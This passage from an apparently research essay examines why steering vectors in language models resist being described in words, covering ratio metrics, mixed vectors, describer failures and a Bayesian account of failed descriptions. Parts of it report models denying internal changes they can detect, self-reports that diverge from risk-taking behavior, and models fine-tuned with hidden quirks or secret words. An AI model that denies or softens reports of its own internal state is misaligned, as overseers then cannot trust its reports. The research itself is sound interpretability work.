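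The main reason seems to be that the training examples disagree. Each pair of examples gives one difference between activations, and the vector is the average of these differences. Braun compared their lengths:

ratio = (average length of the differences) / (length of their average)

The ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and it grows as they cancel out. It was near 2 for the most steerable behaviors and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences were equally long, the average cosine between a difference and the vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. So the vector for the least steerable behaviors is a small remainder after the differences mostly cancel, and a describer may find nothing in it to name.

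However, these scores measure the effect against the label, and a vector can miss its target but consistently do something else, like the vector described earlier that made a model choose the other option. A test of consistency should therefore ignore the label, as the coherence test proposed for discovered vectors does. If the judge in that test does no better than chance, the vector probably has no consistent effect, because the judge should be able to recognize a real effect even if it cannot be put into words.

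Measuring the activations takes less work, but it isn't a safe substitute. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the training differences agreed and when the two groups of activations were clearly separated along the vector. Across 50 behaviors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the separation and how strongly the steered answers showed the trait. The two results don't directly conflict, because Braun and colleagues divided the separation by the spread within each group and scored choices between two answers. But together they leave researchers without a simple number for deciding which vectors are worth describing.

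A vector may also work on some prompts and not others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts into four types. The most common type made up 30 to 90 percent of failures, depending on the family tested. In these failures, the model's activation pointed away from the vector, which the paper takes to mean that the model doesn't represent the concept for that prompt. A correct description of a vector that works only on some prompts needs a condition, such as "when the question is about a person", and a description without one may fail the round trip.

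### Mixtures and damage

Training differences can also disagree because the examples contain several behaviors. The vector then combines them, and a describer who looks for a single quality may find none that fits. Hiramatsu and colleagues split a vector made by contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones. It contained components related to refusing requests, so neither "harmful" nor "refuses" would have described the whole vector. Removing those components changed the model's behavior in a targeted way.

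Steering with each part of a vector separately shows whether the vector is hard to describe because it mixes several things. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) separates warmth from sycophancy in a conversation about eating ice cream. With sycophancy alone, the model agreed with the user and ignored warnings, but it wasn't especially comforting. With warmth alone, it was understanding but suggested healthier alternatives. If each part of a vector has a short description and the combined description reproduces the whole effect, the original attempt failed because it looked for a single name. This may be what happened with the "evil" vector whose trained word suggested dread.

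Strong steering can also make text too incoherent for a describer to describe. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models toward 150 concepts at many strengths and had a judge label 1.42 million answers. An answer counted as a success if it showed the concept and responded coherently to the prompt. Success rates were between 11 and 23 percent, depending on the model and the type of vector. These averages include strengths that were far too low or too high, so they don't mean that most of the vectors were useless. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, and for some concepts a small increase in strength took the answers from showing no effect to being incoherent.

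Poor steering does not indicate that a target is hard to describe, since the concepts that were hardest to steer were among the easiest to describe. Difference-of-means vectors succeeded in 9 to 12 percent of cases for surface features such as emojis, capital letters and bold text, compared with 20 to 30 percent for more abstract concepts.

A tester can check for damage by lowering the steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength that causes no clear degeneration, then choosing the strength below it that best expresses the concept while keeping the text good enough. If the part of the effect that nobody could describe disappears at that strength, it was probably damage. If no strength gives both a clear effect and coherent text, the vector isn't evidence for or against ineffability.

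### When the describer is at fault

Testing a describer on vectors that someone has already described can show whether it is weak, because a weak describer will fail on those too. The weakness can be very specific. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it, then gave the model's activations to several activation oracles and asked them for the word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model gave the exact word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word only 35 percent. A simple classifier could still find the word in the failing oracles' own activations. Someone who had only the failing oracles might have concluded that the concept was hard to name.

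The prompt can matter just as much. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of question and background text when they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether they had added a concept vector. Its accuracy ranged from 50.1 percent, about chance, to 84 percent. The best combination paired a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with meaningless filler text. A document about introspection helped Qwen when the question was more exact, but it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A prompt that works for one describer may therefore be useless or harmful for another, so researchers need to tune the prompt on known vectors for each describer.

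Training can also teach a model to deny that anything has changed. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers removed the direction in Gemma3-27B's activations that normally leads it to refuse requests. At one moderate strength, the model detected 63.8 percent of added vectors instead of 10.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. It both detected the vector and named the concept in 24.1 percent of trials, up from 4.6 percent. In a separate experiment, they trained an extra vector to improve such reports and left it on permanently. This raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. The ordinary model was evidently able to report many vectors that it denied noticing.

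A model might also soften its report, for example by calling cruel answers "direct". Someone else who reads the same answers can check for this. Reading the answers also helps when the vector changes what the model does but not how it describes itself. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports separate steering directions for models' self-reported attitudes to risk and for the risks they take. Vectors that affected behavior kept 92 to 97 percent of that effect after the researchers removed the self-report directions from them. A vector might therefore make a model gamble without changing how the model describes itself.

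In other cases the activations may contain information that is missing from the answers, as in the test where Qwen guessed facts about writers better from explanations of its activations than from the text. The best remedy for all these problems is to try several kinds of describer. If the target is ineffable, describers that do well on known vectors should all fail to describe it.

### Accurate descriptions that fail as prompts

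A description can be right about the kind of change and wrong about the degree. Testing the description at several intensities helps with this. Quoting the steering strength doesn't, because the same number can have very different effects with different vectors. The intensities can be numbers instead of words like "slightly". *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) puts an explicit level in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7", and uses a judge to rate the intensity of the answers on the same scale. If the ratings hardly change between level 1 and level 7, the acting model can't control the attribute by instruction, and the description may still be accurate.

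For some targets, the acting model may be unable to produce the behavior from any prompt. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether language models could imitate the writing styles of ordinary people. Samples of a person's writing improved the imitation, but the models still struggled, especially with informal text. A description of such a style would probably fail too, but that wouldn't show that the style can't be described, because the models struggle even when given examples.

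To find out whether the description or the acting model caused the failure, a tester can give a strong reader the description and a mix of steered and unsteered answers. If the reader can use the description to pick out the steered answers, it conveys the effect, but the acting model can't carry it out. The target is then ineffable only relative to that model. For Gemma-3-4B, this may be true of both the frequent use of "like" and answers that are "more probable under Gemini".

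A prompt also changes behavior by a different route than a vector does, so even a perfect description may not fully reproduce the vector's effect. In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues put more and more steered answers into the prompt as examples, and the model's behavior came to resemble the steered behavior while its activations moved further from the steered ones. The difference in route matters only if the prompt loses some of the behavior, and the hidden-instruction controls measure how much a prompt normally loses.

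### How much evidence is a failure?

An invented example shows how little one failure may prove. Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 vectors with clear, consistent effects and believes that 10 percent of them have ineffable targets. A describer fails on all 100 of those, and it also misses 60 percent of the 900 others, which is 540. It therefore fails on 640 vectors, and the chance that any one of these has an ineffable target is 100/640, or about 16 percent. In general,

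P(ineffable, given a failure) = p / (p + (1 − p)m)

where p is the probability before the test and m is the share of describable vectors that the describer misses.

Suppose three methods fail on the same vector, and their miss rates are 60, 50 and 40 percent. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12 percent of the 900 describable vectors, or 108. The probability that the vector can't be described rises to 100/208, or about 48 percent.

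The true rise is almost certainly smaller, because the methods tend to miss the same vectors. For example, they may all look at short answers or rely on the same language model to write the final description. In the extreme case, the other two methods would miss every vector that the best one misses, so the joint miss rate for all three would be 40 percent, and three failures would raise the probability to only 22 percent. A researcher can measure the joint miss rate by running all three methods on the same known vectors and counting how often they all fail. If the rate were 25 percent, three failures would raise the probability to 31 percent.

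A failure to verbalize a vector supports a strong conclusion only if the methods' miss rate is very low. For a failure to raise the probability that the vector is indescribable from 10 to 90 percent, the methods together could miss only about 1.2 percent of describable vectors. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low, a researcher would need to test about 240 vectors known to be describable, and at least one method would have to succeed on each.

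Larger sets already exist, such as the 821 concepts that Lederman and Mahowald used. But some describers have much higher miss rates. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the ordinary Gemma3-27B both detected the vector and named the concept in only 4.6 percent of trials at the moderate strength. With a miss rate of about 95 percent, one failure would raise a probability of 10 percent to only 10.4 percent. Those vectors also represented simple concepts such as "bread", so the miss rate for a style could be even higher. The known vectors have to resemble the one under test, or the calculation will use the wrong m.

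The example also assumes that the researcher has already removed vectors with no consistent effect. Suppose instead that, of 1,000 vectors, 100 have ineffable targets, 300 have no consistent effect and 600 are describable. If the methods make mistakes independently, all three would fail on every vector in the first two groups and on 72 of the describable ones. A vector that defeated all three methods would then have a 21 percent chance of having an ineffable target and a 64 percent chance of having no consistent effect.

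Finally, the calculation assumes that a judge never passes a wrong description. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows how to measure that error. The researchers fine-tuned models to have known quirks, had an activation oracle describe the changes, and used a lenient judge that accepted any description with enough sign of the right topic. They then had the judge check descriptions of models with one quirk against a different quirk. It wrongly accepted 2.7 to 6.4 percent of them at one layer and none at another. Nearly all the errors came from a single text about a dystopian future with intelligent machines, so the choice of test material can easily produce a false success.

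### Can a long enough text describe anything?

A description can always be longer, but that alone doesn't refute ineffability. A steering vector for Llama-2-7B is only 4,096 numbers, so a text could specify it completely by listing them with the instruction to add them at a certain layer. But a person couldn't use that text to predict the model's answers, and a model couldn't follow it as a prompt. A long list of prompts with their steered answers would be easier to read, but it would be a demonstration that doesn't state what to do with a new prompt.

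Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove a result that seems to support the objection. They construct a single Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and show that for every computable function there is a prompt that makes this Transformer compute it. Each prompt encodes a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine has seven kinds of instruction, such as moving one cell to the left, writing a 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0. The Transformer carries out the program by writing down intermediate steps.

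This theorem is about a network built to run such programs, and it assumes exact arithmetic and allows any number of steps. It doesn't show that an ordinary chat model can follow such a program. The programs also aren't descriptions in the relevant sense, since someone who read thousands of tape movements would be unlikely to realize that they make answers more polite.

The objection refutes the claim that no text could ever specify what a vector does. It leaves open the practical question of whether a readable text of, say, 1,000 words can get the behavior from a particular model. Researchers can test this by searching for the best description at 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 words, with the same number of attempts at each length, and scoring the results on new prompts. If the score is still rising at 1,000 words, the text was too short, and if it rises with the number of attempts, the search was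 too brief. A score that levels off well below the target would be more interesting, provided that descriptions of known vectors do well at the same lengths. Otherwise the model may just be bad at following long prompts.

### What would support ineffability

A convincing case would start with a vector that clearly affects many kinds of prompt at a strength where the text stays coherent. Strong describers would fail on it but succeed on matched controls, vectors with known descriptions and effects of a similar kind and size. Some controls should have long, unusual descriptions, since a vector made from the instruction "be formal" is too easy to describe. Long readable prompts would also fail to produce the behavior, but prompts containing examples or a trained embedding would produce it.

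If examples or an embedding succeed, this shows that the model can produce the behavior without the vector. Examples are better evidence than an embedding because they are ordinary text. Xu and colleagues found that a few examples often provide most of the benefit for broad targets, so this part of the test may not need many.

The table gives invented results for four possible explanations. The first column of figures shows how often a judge recognizes the vector's answers among ten choices, and the second shows how often the describers succeed on the controls. The last two show how much of the gap the best long description and ten examples each close.

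| Explanation | Answers recognized (%) | Success on controls (%) | Gap closed by description (%) | Gap closed by examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable target | 90 | 85 | 20 | 88 |
| No consistent effect | 12 | 85 | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Weak describers | 90 | 25 | 20 | 88 |
| Model can't produce the behavior from a prompt | 90 | 85 | 20 | 25 |

Even the pattern in the first row could also arise because a model can imitate examples but can't follow an accurate description of what they have in common. The test with a strong reader would help here too. If the reader can recognize the steered answers after seeing examples, but not after seeing any of the descriptions, the descriptions are missing something that the examples convey. If the reader does as well with one of the descriptions as with the examples, that description captures the target, and the acting model couldn't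 follow it.
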